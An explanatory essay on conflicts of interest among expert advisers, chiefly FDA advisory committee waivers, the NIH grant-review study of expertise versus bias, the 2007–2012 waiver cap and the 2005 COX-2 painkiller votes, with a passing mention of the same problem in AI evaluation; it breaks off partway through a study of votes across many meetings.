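# The unconflicted-expert problem in small specialist fields: precedents from drug and audit regulation, and their use in AI evaluation

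## Why the people who know most often have conflicts of interest

Regulators, courts and investors often depend on outside specialists to tell them whether a drug is safe or a company's accounts are honest. In a small field, most of the qualified specialists have at some point worked for, or taken research money from, companies with a stake in the answer. Whoever appoints an expert then has to choose between one with a conflict of interest and one who knows less about the subject. The difficulty of finding someone who is both qualified and free of such ties is the unconflicted-expert problem. Medicine and auditing have long had this problem. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has for decades taken advice from advisory committees (panels of outside experts who usually meet in public and often vote), and companies have traditionally paid their own auditors. The problem now also arises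 with frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because few people outside the companies that build them are equipped to test them.

### Conflict of interest is not bias

A person has a conflict of interest when they have to exercise judgement on someone else's behalf and have an interest that tends to make that judgement less reliable than it would normally be. *Conflicted scientists* (McComas, Tuite and Sherman, 2005) takes this definition from the ethicist Michael Davis and compares a conflict to an inherited gene that raises the risk of an illness without making it certain. A conflict therefore does not show that a judgement was biased. A scientist who takes speaking fees from a company and then advises the government on that company's drug has a conflict from the moment she joins the panel, even if everything she says there is fair.

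The most direct response to a conflict of interest is recusal, which means excluding the person, by choice or by order, from the matter. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds biomedical research, expects reviewers to recuse themselves whenever they feel unable to give objective advice, however small the interest. A waiver is formal permission for a person with a financial conflict to take part anyway, usually because the agency needs what that person knows. *Ensuring Committee Integrity*, a 1992 National Academies study of FDA advisory committees, explains that an agency granting a waiver acknowledges the conflict but lifts the adviser's criminal liability for taking part (US law has its own tests for when the FDA may do this). Disclosure means making the interest public. The expert still takes part, and everyone else decides how far to discount the advice.

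Most conflict-of-interest rules deal with money, because shares and consulting fees are easy to count. But an expert's reputation can also depend on a particular view. The National Academies committee used the term "intellectual bias" for cases where an adviser is so convinced of an answer, or so publicly identified with it, that he or she cannot approach the question with an open mind, or cannot appear to. The committee treated this separately because the federal restrictions it was examining addressed only financial interests. A researcher who has argued for twenty years that a class of drugs is dangerous may have no shares to declare, but may still be at least as hard to persuade as the manufacturer's consultant.

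There is also reason to expect some bias in experts whom nobody has paid. *The Quality of Expertise*, a theoretical article, starts from the observation that people choose to research a question because they believe the research will be fruitful. If people's guesses about the value of their own work are right on average, those who enter an area are disproportionately those who guessed high, so its specialists will, as a group, be too optimistic about it. Removing everyone with a financial tie therefore leaves a panel that is still biased, in ways that are harder to see.

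### The shared pool dilemma

McComas, Tuite and Sherman coined the term "shared pool dilemma" for cases where a regulator and the industry it regulates want the same few specialists. The qualities that make a scientist useful to the FDA also make her useful to a drug company, which often hires her first, as a consultant or paid speaker. Other experts have a stake because they make or use the product. People who own blood banks generally do not sit on the FDA's blood products committee, and plastic surgeons have been controversial members of medical device panels. Even a scientist who has never taken a fee may work at a university that takes industry grants.

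The dilemma assumes that the number of qualified experts is finite and that a conflict may lead a person to act with bias. McComas and colleagues mildly question both assumptions. Universities grant thousands of advanced degrees a year, new methods make old knowledge obsolete, and US law on advisory committees sets no standard for who counts as an expert, so an agency short of candidates can look for a different kind. But a committee that meets next month has to choose from the people who exist now, and the experience it wants usually takes a long career to acquire. Conflicts may often not lead to bias, but agencies worry about appearances as well as conduct, so even an agency that trusts its advisers will tend to screen them strictly, which shrinks the pool further.

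McComas and colleagues, working with the FDA commissioner's office, surveyed the advisers at 11 advisory committee meetings between February and July 2003. Of the 139 members present, 92 replied. On scales from 1 to 7, they rated the process 6.1 on average for impartiality, and the conflict-of-interest procedures 6.1 for fairness to the public and 6.0 for fairness to committee members. Members who had attended more meetings tended to think the procedures were less fair to members (a correlation of −0.27), and were also more likely to have had to step aside at least once.

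The written comments, from 50 of the members, were less positive. Several members resented having to reveal what companies paid them, and one thought that public disclosure would expose members to attack by envious colleagues and deter good candidates. One wrote that the FDA "prefers ignorance to perceived conflicts". Another had attended meetings where the most knowledgeable person was not allowed to vote. McComas and colleagues concluded that many advisers seemed more troubled by colleagues who lacked expertise than by those with minor conflicts.

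That is good evidence of what insiders object to, but not of whether their objections are justified. Everyone who answered had already passed the screening, and people who give their time to a committee have a motive to think well of it. Some respondents were non-voting industry representatives, whose answers can't be separated out because the replies were anonymous. McComas and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They also did not examine whether any committee's advice turned out to be correct.

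The dilemma is worst in small fields, partly because there are fewer people to choose from. Suppose that four in five specialists have some tie to industry. In a field of 500, that leaves 100 without one, and an agency can easily fill a panel of nine. In a field of 30, it leaves six, too few for the panel even if they are all available and cover every sub-speciality between them.

Concentrated funding makes the problem worse. When two or three companies pay for most of the work in a field, nearly every tie is to the product's maker or a direct rival, and a rival's consultant has a stake in the product's failure. A scientist who consults for one firm can still judge most other firms' products if the field's money comes from public grants, charities and dozens of companies.

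The third difficulty is access. Much of the material in an application to sell a drug or device is confidential and belongs to the company. A researcher who wants to study the product early needs samples, data or permission, and the arrangement that supplies them often ties the researcher to the company. In such a field people acquire the knowledge and the conflict at the same time, so careful recruiting cannot separate the two. The National Academies committee saw something close to this in 1992, especially in biotechnology, where companies had turned to academic researchers to help develop and test their products. It found that at least one adviser had a potential financial conflict at every meeting, and that the law, as then interpreted, was broad enough to affect virtually every adviser. But it did not find evidence that large numbers of advisers were taking part in decisions in which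 they had significant personal financial interests.

### Putting bias and ignorance on one scale

Whether a regulator should prefer the expert with a conflict depends on two quantities, and statisticians have a standard way of adding them up. Suppose that a judge has to estimate some number, such as a drug's true risk on a scale of 100. Write the judge's error as *b* + *e*, where *b* is a constant lean in one direction (the bias) and *e* is random error that averages zero. Square the error and take the average. The cross term 2*be* vanishes, because *e* averages zero, and what remains is

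expected squared error = bias² + variance,

where the variance is the square of the random error's standard deviation. A conflict of interest threatens to raise the bias. A lack of expertise raises the variance.

In a hypothetical case, an expert with a tie to the company has a bias of 3 and a random error with a standard deviation of 4, which gives an expected squared error of 3² + 4² = 25. A less expert judge with no tie has a bias of 0 and a standard deviation of 6, which gives an expected squared error of 36. If the regulator can consult only one of them, it should consult the expert with the tie.

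Suppose it instead convenes nine people of one kind or the other and averages their estimates. If their errors are independent, averaging divides the variance by nine but leaves the bias unchanged, since all nine tied experts lean the same way. The tied panel's error is 9 + 16/9, or about 10.8, and the untied panel's is 36/9, or 4. Averaging more than makes up for the untied judges' lesser knowledge, and in this example it does so even with panels of three.

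Independence is a strong assumption, however, because panel members have often read the same papers and company data, and they then talk to each other. Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues, who consider members' influence on each other important to the quality of a committee's decisions, studied it in a field experiment with 247 medical school faculty members who were reviewing research proposals. If the errors of any two members correlate at *r*, the variance of the average of *n* estimates is the individual variance times (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. For nine members and a correlation of 0.5, that factor is 5/9, and the tied panel again does better, at 17.9 against 20.

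| | One judge | Nine judges, independent errors | Nine judges, errors correlated at 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tied experts | 25 | 10.8 | 17.9 |
| Untied, less expert judges | 36 | 4 | 20 |

With nine members each, the two panels are equally accurate at a correlation of about 0.38. At 0.5, the untied panel remains less accurate however large both panels grow, with errors approaching 17 for the tied panel and 18 for the untied one. The case for excluding tied experts is therefore strongest where a regulator can find several outsiders who form their opinions independently, which is difficult in a small field.

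A regulator could correct for a bias of known size. If it knew that experts with ties to firms were always 3 points too favourable, it could subtract 3, keep their knowledge, and do better with them in every column of the table. This is roughly the hope behind disclosure. In practice nobody knows the size of the bias, which differs from person to person, and an adviser who expects a correction can exaggerate to offset it. Biases can also cancel if the panel includes people with ties to competing firms, but only if the opposing biases are about equal.

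The squared-error sum also omits how errors add up across decisions. Over a hundred decisions, random errors roughly even out, while a bias of 3 points towards the company affects all hundred. A regulator who cares about being too lenient overall, as well as about the size of a typical mistake, has reason to put more weight on bias than the sum does.

### What happened when NIH reviewers judged their own areas

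Few estimates of these quantities exist. The economist Danielle Li produced what was, to her knowledge, the first empirical estimate of the trade-off, using the committees of scientists that score NIH grant applications. *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2013) analysed 93,558 applications for the NIH's main research grant between 1992 and 2005. The figures that follow come from this 2013 draft, not from the article published four years later.

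Li counted a reviewer and an applicant as related if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. She also measured the quality of the applications, including the ones the NIH turned down. She could do this because applicants for these grants have to show so many preliminary results that they tend to publish the work even if they don't get the grant. Li matched the titles of applications to articles that the same applicant published on the same topic within a year of the review, too soon for the grant to have paid for them, and counted the citations those articles received.

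Good scientists get more citations from everyone, including reviewers, so a related applicant may simply be better. To account for this, Li used the difference between the committees' "permanent" members, who serve four-year terms, and their temporary members, who have similar scientific records but less influence. She compared applicants at the same meeting who had been cited by the same number of reviewers but by different numbers of permanent members. Any difference in their treatment should then come from the influence of the reviewers who knew their work.

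Each additional permanent reviewer whose work was related to an applicant's raised that applicant's chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, or 3.1 percent. About 0.5 points of that increase came from bias rather than the quality of the application, and helped the applicant as much as a quarter of a standard deviation improvement in quality would. But committees also distinguished good work from bad more accurately when a permanent member knew the area. Their decisions were over 50 percent more sensitive to quality for those applicants, so a weak proposal could do worse with a reviewer from its own field.

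To weigh the two effects, Li recalculated the funding decisions as if applicants related to permanent members had been strangers to them. About 2,500 applications switched between funded and unfunded. Fewer related applicants got money, and the research the NIH would have funded was two to three percent worse, as measured by later citations and publications. The published article, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (Li, 2017), is slightly more guarded and says that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) reports the article's estimate of the loss from excluding closely linked reviewers as around 3 percent.

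In Li's study, the value of reviewers' knowledge narrowly outweighed the harm from their bias. It is unclear how far this result applies to drug panels or auditors, because the ties Li studied were intellectual. NIH rules already excluded an applicant's co-authors, colleagues and former advisers from both the discussion and the vote, so she measured the bias of the remaining reviewers, none of whom stood to receive money from the applicant. A consultant to the company whose product is under review could easily have a larger bias and no more knowledge. Li said in Kellogg Insight's *When the Experts Are Biased* (2013) that in financial regulation the harm from bias might well exceed the value of expertise, but that nobody yet knew.

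Even the direction of an intellectual bias is uncertain. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* (Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson, 2016) cites an earlier experiment with blinded applications in which reviewers were harsher on work close to their own. The reviewers may have noticed more of its flaws or seen it as competition.

The squared-error sum doesn't account for people ignoring advice they know is biased, which can happen in Li's theoretical model. In the model, a reviewer advises a committee that knows the reviewer favours related work. While the bias is small, the committee follows the advice because it values the information. Past a certain point, the committee ignores the advice and so loses the reviewer's knowledge, however much the reviewer knows.

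Relying on insiders can also do harm over time. Li argued that scientists who expect the committee to be biased against their field may put less work into their research, and she told the American Economic Association that students who see a discipline as clubby may never enter it. If that happens often, there will be fewer outsiders to call on later, and a comparison of one year's grants would not show it.

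### What a regulator can change

Drug regulators have mostly dealt with conflicts of interest through their choice of experts. They can exclude experts with conflicts, which reduces bias but increases random error if the replacements know less. They can waive the exclusion for someone they cannot replace, or disclose the conflict and let others decide how much to discount the expert's views. They can also dilute the expert's influence by adding members without conflicts or by letting the expert speak but not vote, a compromise that McComas and colleagues favour.

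Other institutions have left experts in their existing jobs and changed who pays or appoints them. The Indian state of Gujarat changed how pollution auditors were paid, so that their income no longer came from the firms they inspected. In court, a judge can pick an expert witness instead of leaving the choice to the two sides.

The remaining option is to enlarge the supply of qualified people. An agency can train or employ its own specialists. It can also accept scientists without the usual long career or experience with the product, as McComas and colleagues suggest, though critics may again accuse it of preferring ignorance. Training takes years, so a regulator with a product to review now has to rely on the people already available.

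## FDA waivers for advisers with company ties

The FDA has about 30 advisory committees. Its staff screen members for financial conflicts before each meeting, because someone with no stake in one company's drug may own shares in the maker of the next. Most members work at universities or hospitals. The law classes them as special government employees, who serve the government for no more than 130 days a year. The criminal conflict-of-interest statute that covers full-time officials also applies to them. A member who votes on a drug while holding a large block of shares in its maker commits a crime unless the FDA has given permission first.

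### From disclosure form to decision

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, described the screening process in *FDA Advisory Committees* (2008). FDA reviewers list the companies and products that the committee's advice on the meeting's topic could affect. Committee staff send the list to each member with Form 3410, a confidential financial report. Members report any shares, jobs, consulting work, research grants, patents, expert-witness work and speaking fees connected with the topic, along with the interests of a spouse, dependent children and business partners. An employer's holdings also count. Under the rules in FDA's *Public Availability of Advisory Committee Members' Financial Interest Information and Waivers* (2014), a professor has a conflict if she knows that her university owns shares in the drug's maker.

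The FDA relies largely on what members disclose. According to GAO's later review, also titled *FDA Advisory Committees* (2026), officials do not check the forms against other sources, which they regard as unreliable or not directly relevant. One possible source is Open Payments, a federal database of drug and device company payments to doctors. Peter Lurie, a former FDA associate commissioner who now runs the Center for Science in the Public Interest, an advocacy group, asked the agency in *Testimony of Peter Lurie, MD, MPH* (2024) whether looking members up there was a standard part of screening.

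Staff in the FDA's ethics office review the forms. When they find a conflict, they can exclude the member or accept the member's decision to step aside. If the FDA thinks the committee needs that person, it can grant a waiver or an appearance authorization, each of which has its own legal test.

18 U.S.C. 208, *Acts affecting a personal financial interest* (2009), authorizes financial waivers. Subsection (a) forbids federal employees from taking part personally and substantially in a matter that will directly and predictably affect their finances. Under subsection (b)(1), the agency can waive this ban if it decides that the interest is too small to be likely to compromise the person's work for the government.

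Subsection (b)(3) covers only special government employees on advisory committees. Under the U.S. Code, the responsible official must certify in writing that the committee's need for the person outweighs the risk from the conflict. In terms of the squared-error sum, a (b)(1) waiver requires a finding that the likely bias is small, while a (b)(3) waiver can allow a larger bias in return for expertise.

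*Personal and business relationships* (5 C.F.R. 2635.502) sets the test for appearance authorizations. These cover members who have no disqualifying financial interest but whose impartiality a reasonable person who knew the facts might question, for example because of a close relationship with one of the companies involved. The FDA may let such a member take part if the government's interest in their participation outweighs the concern that a reasonable person may doubt the integrity of the agency's programs and operations.

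The FDA can also hear from an expert without giving them a vote. GAO's 2008 report describes limited waivers, which let a member join the discussion but not vote. Guest speakers, whom the FDA invites to present scientific information, don't need a waiver, but they have to acknowledge their ties at the meeting. At 17 meetings held between June 2018 and May 2025 by the committees that review opioids, 15 of the 22 guest speakers made statements about their financial interests.

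### A waiver for a spine surgeon

On January 10, 2025, the FDA's committee on anaesthetics and painkillers met to discuss condoliase, an injection for leg pain caused by a herniated disc. One of the invited voters, an orthopaedic surgeon at a veterans' hospital in Orlando, owned stock worth between $25,000 and $50,000 in two competing firms. Any bias from the stock would have been against the drug.

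The FDA used a (b)(1) waiver because the surgeon was a regular federal employee and therefore ineligible for a (b)(3) waiver. FDA commissioner Califf decided that the stock was not substantial enough to affect the surgeon's work (*Waiver to Allow Participation in a Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee*, Califf, 2024). The agency took into account that the two holdings together made up less than 5 percent of his investments outside real estate.

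Yet much of the waiver concerns how much the committee needed him. He would be one of only two surgeons on the panel, and Califf thought a balanced panel had to include both an orthopaedic surgeon and a neurosurgeon. Califf also described the available expertise as limited. Need is the central test in (b)(3), but the FDA evidently gives it weight under (b)(1) as well.

Califf signed the waiver three weeks before the meeting. The FDA must post waivers on its website at least 15 days before a meeting, unless it learns of the conflict late. The posting must give the FDA's reasons for the waiver and the type and size of the member's interest. Members who need a waiver must agree to this disclosure to take part in the meeting.

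The FDA discloses much less about its other conflict-of-interest decisions. It usually keeps the reasons for recusals private, and it does not publish appearance authorizations because officials believe that government ethics regulations generally forbid it. Lurie argued that critics who look only at waivers judge the FDA's screening by the advisers it let through and overlook those it kept out. GAO's counts support his argument. On 17 drug committees other than the two that review opioids, GAO found 123 recusals and 51 waivers between June 2018 and September 2024.

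Lurie also wanted the FDA to publish appearance authorizations, partly because outsiders who discover a tie covered by one often present it as an undisclosed conflict. These authorizations affect more advisers than the published waivers do. In fiscal years 2018 to 2024, the FDA granted 87 appearance authorizations to members of its drug committees, compared with 51 waivers over a slightly shorter period.

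### Are the experts with ties better qualified?

The case for waivers depends on the claim that advisers who need them know more than those who don't. The FDA commissioned a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to test this claim. *Measuring Conflict of Interest and Expertise on FDA Advisory Committees* (Ackerley, Eyraud and Mazzotta, 2007) examined 16 meetings held between December 2005 and October 2006. Of the 124 standing members involved, who serve fixed terms, 32 had waivers.

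Ackerley and colleagues scored each member on total years of experience, years of clinical experience, number of publications and h-index. (A scientist has an h-index of 20 if 20 of her papers have at least 20 citations each.) They put each measure on a common scale with the formula

scaled value = (value − lowest in sample) / (highest in sample − lowest in sample),

so that the lowest member scored 0 and the highest scored 1. The average of the four scaled values was the member's expertise index.

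Members with waivers had a higher mean index than members without (0.40 versus 0.31), a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.003). On average, members with waivers also had more publications (233 versus 149), a higher h-index (29 versus 22) and about three more years of experience. The difference in the index remained significant when any one of its four measures was dropped.

The index measures seniority and output, not knowledge of the drug under discussion, as Ackerley and colleagues acknowledge. The gap between members with and without waivers may also partly reflect how the FDA chooses which conflicts to waive. The FDA grants many waivers because it judges that it needs the member's expertise, and the members it recuses don't attend. If it tends to waive the conflicts of eminent people and recuse the rest, members with waivers will look more expert even if ties to industry are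 equally common at every level of expertise.

In the study, the median value of the financial interests behind a waiver was $14,500, and more of the conflicts involved competitors of the company whose product was under review than the company itself. The size of a member's interest did not correlate significantly with expertise, which suggests that the FDA could have refused waivers for the largest conflicts without systematically losing its most expert advisers.

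### The search for substitutes

Ackerley and colleagues then looked for experts who could replace the advisers with waivers. They took the four meetings with the most waivers, which involved 17 such advisers, and searched publication databases and medical school websites for others in the same fields. After closely reviewing about 212 experts, they chose 70 candidates, at least three for each adviser. The search took about 88 hours. The candidates' average expertise index was 0.54, compared with 0.40 for members with waivers, although the candidates' scores left out clinical experience because the data were not available.

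FDA staff then searched the candidates' published papers for statements about conflicts. Thirty-two candidates had disclosed financial conflicts, and 30 had declared none. Another five had indirect ties, such as company grants, and staff found no information on the remaining three. On these figures, pharmacology was the only field without enough substitutes.

| Field | Advisers with waivers | Candidates declaring no conflict |
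| --- | --- | --- |
| Pharmacology | 2 | 1 |
| Clinical pharmacology | 1 | 1 |
| Endocrinology | 1 | 1 |
| Lung disease and asthma | 1 | 1 |
| Health literacy | 1 | 2 |
| Oncology nursing | 1 | 3 |
| Biostatistics | 2 | 5 |
| Oncology or haematology | 3 | 6 |
| Clinical neurology | 5 | 10 |

Ackerley and colleagues nevertheless called the prospect of a conflict-free panel "speculative", mainly because the search method missed known conflicts. When FDA staff ran the same search on the 17 advisers already known to have conflicts, it found financial disclosures for only 11. Three of the 17 had declared in print that they had no conflicts. Some had perhaps published before they acquired the interest, or had not followed the journal's rules. The FDA's definition of a conflict is also broader than many journals', since it includes an employer's shares. Some of the 30 candidates who appeared to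 have no conflicts would therefore have needed waivers.

A rough calculation suggests that about 9 of the 30 candidates who looked clean had hidden conflicts. If the search caught 11 in every 17 conflicts among the candidates, the 32 it found imply about 49 in total. If 3 in every 17 people with conflicts declare none, about 9 of those 49 would have looked clean. That leaves about 21 candidates for 17 places, which is enough overall. But three fields had exactly one candidate for one place, so a single hidden conflict or refusal there would have left a gap. The estimate is shaky because it rests on only 17 people, all of whom the FDA already knew to have conflicts.

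Nobody had contacted the 70 candidates, so it was also unclear whether they would serve or work well on a committee. The search did not account for the balance of sex, ethnicity and region that the FDA seeks in a committee. Candidates matched by broad field might not know the particular topic, and the FDA would have to screen them again whenever the topic changed. Ackerley and colleagues expected this to cost much more than existing recruitment and to delay public health decisions.

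These are good reasons to call the result uncertain. But the study also suggests that any equally qualified group would probably need numerous waivers, which is a stronger claim than its table supports. And 88 hours for 70 names doesn't look prohibitive, although screening and recruiting them would have taken longer.

The FDA also had a stake in the answer, because it wanted to keep its power to grant waivers. It commissioned and paid for the study, and its staff carried out the search for conflicts and helped write the report's interpretation of the results. This conflict of interest doesn't show that the conclusion was biased, and Ackerley and colleagues disclosed the FDA's role and published enough detail for readers to check the reasoning.

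### GAO's case for looking further afield

In 2008 GAO examined how the FDA recruited advisers. FDA staff told it that word of mouth was their most effective method, because existing members and staff knew what the work involved. But this method reaches only people whom members and staff already know, and two former members warned that it could make committees self-perpetuating. GAO concluded that the FDA might have eased the shortage by making more effort to reach retired experts, academics, statisticians and epidemiologists.

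Some recruiting methods would have cost the FDA very little. The Association of American Medical Colleges was not helping the FDA recruit, but an official there said it would advertise vacancies on its website for free if asked. The Environmental Protection Agency let people nominate themselves online for its Science Advisory Board and published candidates' names for public comment before making appointments.

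The Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, objected that none of the groups GAO suggested would necessarily have fewer conflicts. Most committee members were already academics, and academics take industry money. Retired experts may consult privately or fall behind, and one FDA official thought that those retired for more than two years were usually out of touch with current technology.

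The department's objection is weakest for statisticians. In the Eastern Research Group search, five of the seven biostatistics candidates declared no conflicts, compared with two of the 12 in pharmacology and clinical pharmacology. Representatives of two consumer groups told GAO that statisticians and epidemiologists might have fewer conflicts than clinicians and would bring a different focus. The FDA said in 2007 that it would add more epidemiologists to its drug committees. A statistician can assess whether a trial supports a company's claims, but can't replace a pharmacologist on how the drug behaves in the body. Recruiting more statisticians would make a panel less dependent on industry's consultants only as far as the FDA was willing to change the mix of expertise.

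GAO relied on interviews, including 12 with former committee members, and did not test whether wider recruitment worked. So neither GAO nor Ackerley and colleagues established how many qualified people without conflicts would have accepted an invitation.

### The cap on waivers, 2007 to 2012

The FDA Amendments Act became law in September 2007, a month before Ackerley and colleagues delivered their report. It required the FDA to recruit more widely at universities and professional societies, and to review candidates' finances before appointing them instead of waiting until a meeting approached. It also tightened the test for waivers. Since 1997, committee members with a conflict had needed a finding that they provided "essential expertise" before they could vote on new drugs. The Act applied a similar test to anyone with a conflict who took part in any FDA advisory committee.

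The Act also capped the rate of waivers, measured as the number of waivers divided by the number of places at meetings, so the FDA could not comply simply by holding fewer meetings. The cap tightened by five percentage points a year, from 95 percent in fiscal year 2008 to 75 percent in 2012. These figures are more plausibly percentages of the earlier waiver rate, because GAO's 2008 report describes a cut in the rate that reached 25 percent over five years. GAO's 2026 report describes them as shares of all places, but a cap of that kind would have had no effect, because far fewer than 75 percent of participants had waivers. Appearance authorizations did not count towards the cap.

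Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) and James Cooper and Joseph Golec (2019) found that waivers on drug committees became less frequent between the late 1990s and the early 2010s. They linked the decline from late 2008 onwards to the Act.

The cap can't explain the whole decline. GAO reviewed 83 meetings from 2004 and 2006 and found that 200 of the 1,218 participants, or about 16 percent, had a waiver or an appearance authorization. The FDA had granted 43 appearance authorizations for those meetings, so at least 157 participants, or 13 percent, had a financial waiver. Cutting that rate by a quarter would have left it just below 10 percent. But in fiscal years 2015 to 2024, after the cap had ended, the number of waivers ranged from zero to almost 4 percent of the number of participants.

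A change in FDA policy may be part of the explanation. The agency's guidance, drafted in March 2007 and finalised in August 2008, generally barred members with more than $50,000 in disqualifying interests from taking part. In the Eastern Research Group sample, about 17 percent of the conflicts exceeded that amount. Screening people before appointment would also have reduced the need for waivers. Some experts may have stayed away because of the publicity. An FDA official told GAO that advisers "feel like they are in fishbowls" and worry that a waiver will taint them.

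A fall in waivers can therefore mean that the FDA found equally good people without ties, replaced experts with people who knew less, or left places empty. Waiver counts can't distinguish between these outcomes, so the fall is not evidence that the cap improved or damaged the committees' advice.

The FDA and the drug industry were arguing against strict limits before the cap existed. The agency maintained that it needed the power to grant waivers to get the most expert advice. A representative of the industry's trade association, the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America, told GAO that he would question whether someone with few or no conflicts had the expertise to serve. But in the Eastern Research Group sample, the highest scorer had no waiver, even on the index that favoured members with waivers.

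The Food and Drug Administration Safety and Innovation Act of 2012 removed the cap on waivers. According to the FDA's 2014 guidance, the Act also removed the requirement for "essential expertise", which left the agency with the general tests in 18 U.S.C. 208. The Act still required the FDA to publish waivers before meetings.

### Fewer waivers, and less guidance

Waivers are now uncommon and concentrated in a few fields. Between June 2018 and September 2024, the FDA granted 24 to members of its cancer drug committee, the Oncologic Drugs Advisory Committee. That was nearly half of all waivers on the drug committees, although the cancer committee accounted for only about a quarter of the invitations. It also had 57 recusals, nearly half the total. Eight of the committees in GAO's table had no waivers over the same period.

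The FDA recused members of its cancer committee in 8.5 percent of invitations, compared with 3.5 percent on the other non-opioid drug committees, and granted them waivers in 3.6 percent, compared with 1.4 percent. The cancer committee met more often than any other, but that doesn't explain the difference, because these are rates per invitation. The low overall rate therefore obscures how often the FDA still has to choose between excluding a cancer expert and accepting a conflict.

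Outsiders now have less information about how the FDA makes that choice. Its 2008 guidance set out a 10-step procedure for deciding whether a member had a financial conflict and whether the need for their services outweighed it. The agency withdrew the guidance in 2019, intending to update it for the 2012 Act and other changes, and had not published a replacement by March 2026. Officials told GAO in July 2025 that a draft was under review. The statutory tests remain public, but they are so general that much depends on how staff apply them. A reader of the spine surgeon's waiver can see why the FDA let him serve despite his stock, but not how much stock would have ruled him out.

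GAO recommended that the FDA set a date for the new guidance and, in the meantime, publish its current method. It also asked the agency to explain how it decides which guest speakers with conflicts may take part. The department agreed with all three recommendations.

### Industry representatives and expert panels

In April 2025 the FDA commissioner, Marty Makary, announced that the agency would remove industry representatives from advisory committees wherever the law allowed. He said that the presence of industry employees "represents a cozy relationship" between the FDA and the companies it regulates (Goldberg, 2025, *COI statement prohibits “unseemly advocacy,” “undue influence” by industry rep on ODAC*).

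The change affected industry representatives, who are a different group from the advisers who need waivers. They sit on committees openly to speak for companies, cannot vote, and are exempt from the conflict-of-interest rules for other members. For committees on new drugs, the law requires the FDA to include a representative of manufacturers not directly affected by the matter under discussion, so Makary could not remove them all. In Inside Health Policy's *In Vague Announcement, FDA Says It Will Cut Ad Comm Conflicts* (2025), one expert said the policy resembled the existing one and called it "an announcement of nothing". Another researcher worried that the agency might be making room for less qualified advisers who shared the administration's views. Three months later, the cancer drug committee still had an industry representative, and a new conflict-of-interest statement prohibited "unseemly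 advocacy".

The FDA has also begun to take advice outside the committee system. In 2025 it held five meetings of "expert panels", at which scientists discuss the evidence on a topic and recommend regulatory action. FDA officials told GAO that these panels are not subject to the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which requires committees' advice to be independent and open to the public. The FDA's duty to publish waivers 15 days before a meeting applies only to advisory committees, as do its annual counts of recusals and waivers. GAO did not include the panels in its review.

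## How FDA advisers with company ties voted, and what disclosure does

In February 2005 an FDA advisory committee spent three days on three widely used painkillers, Merck's Vioxx and Pfizer's Celebrex and Bextra. Merck had stopped selling Vioxx the previous September. *FDA advisers warn* (Lenzer, 2005) reported that the committee decided all three carried serious risks of heart attack and stroke. It asked for "black box" warnings, the FDA's most prominent kind, but did not recommend a ban. It voted 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex on sale. The other two votes were close, at 17 to 13 for keeping Bextra, with two abstentions, and 17 to 15 for letting Vioxx return, according to California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

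A week later the New York Times reported that ten of the 32 members had worked for companies with a stake in these drugs. The Center for Science in the Public Interest had found the ties by searching medical journals and other public records. CBS News named the companies as Merck, Pfizer and Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar painkiller. Without the ten, the committee would have voted 12 to 8 to withdraw Bextra and 14 to 8 against the return of Vioxx.

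| Drug | All 32 members (for–against) | The ten with ties | The other 22 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrex | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Bextra | 17–13, 2 abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, 2 abstentions |
| Vioxx | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

These figures are consistent with each other and with a later summary in the Journal of the American Medical Association, which reported that 93 percent of votes by members with ties were favourable, compared with 56 percent of votes by the rest. The 93 percent is 28 votes out of 30, so all ten members with ties must have supported Celebrex. The 56 percent is 37 out of 66, counting the two abstentions as not in favour.

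The recount shows that the ten decided two of the three results. If two of them had switched sides, the Vioxx vote would have been reversed, and three could have reversed the Bextra vote. The gap between the two groups is also hard to attribute to chance. If the 32 Vioxx votes were assigned at random, the ten would get nine or more of the 17 favourable ones only about six times in a thousand. That calculation slightly overstates the critics' case, because this meeting is remembered for its gap.

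But the recount can't show why the ten voted as they did. Its totals also apply only if the FDA would have left their seats empty. If the FDA had filled them with people who voted like the other 22, only about 12 of the 32 members would have supported either drug. If it had found specialists with the same knowledge as the ten, and that knowledge was the reason for their votes, the results might have been the same.

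Subtracting ten votes also doesn't remove what those members said over three days. *Innovation Adoption by Committee*, an economic study of FDA panels, estimates that deliberation makes their decisions significantly more accurate. The other 22 might have voted differently if the ten had not taken part in the discussion, but it is hard to guess in which direction.

The committee's reputation suffered regardless. Senator Chuck Grassley wrote to the FDA that the votes were now "justly or unjustly, tainted", according to Pink Sheet's *COX-2 Cmte. Conflict Of Interest Disclosure Is Subject Of Grassley Inquiry* (2005).

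### Votes at hundreds of meetings

Peter Lurie, then at the advocacy group Public Citizen, led the first large study of whether such gaps were typical, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie, Almeida and colleagues, 2006). He and his colleagues read the transcripts of 221 meetings that the FDA's drug committees held between 2001 and 2004. At least one adviser disclosed a conflict at 73 percent of the meetings. Only 76 meetings had a usable yes-or-no vote on a specific product. The painkiller meeting took place too late to be included, and the FDA had in any case classed it as a meeting on general issues.

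Lurie and colleagues repeated the recount for each meeting, and the outcome never changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed* reported that the FDA's supporters took this as proof that the agency's conflict-of-interest policy was working. The newspaper applied the result to all 221 meetings, but the recount covered far fewer. Only 43 of the 76 meetings had any voters with conflicts to remove.

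At 31 of those 43 meetings, removing the advisers with ties made the vote less favourable to the drug, typically by three votes. Much of this change is arithmetic and would occur without any bias. Many of the votes were unanimous, and if a committee supports a drug by 12 to 0, removing any three members cuts the margin to nine, whatever their reasons.

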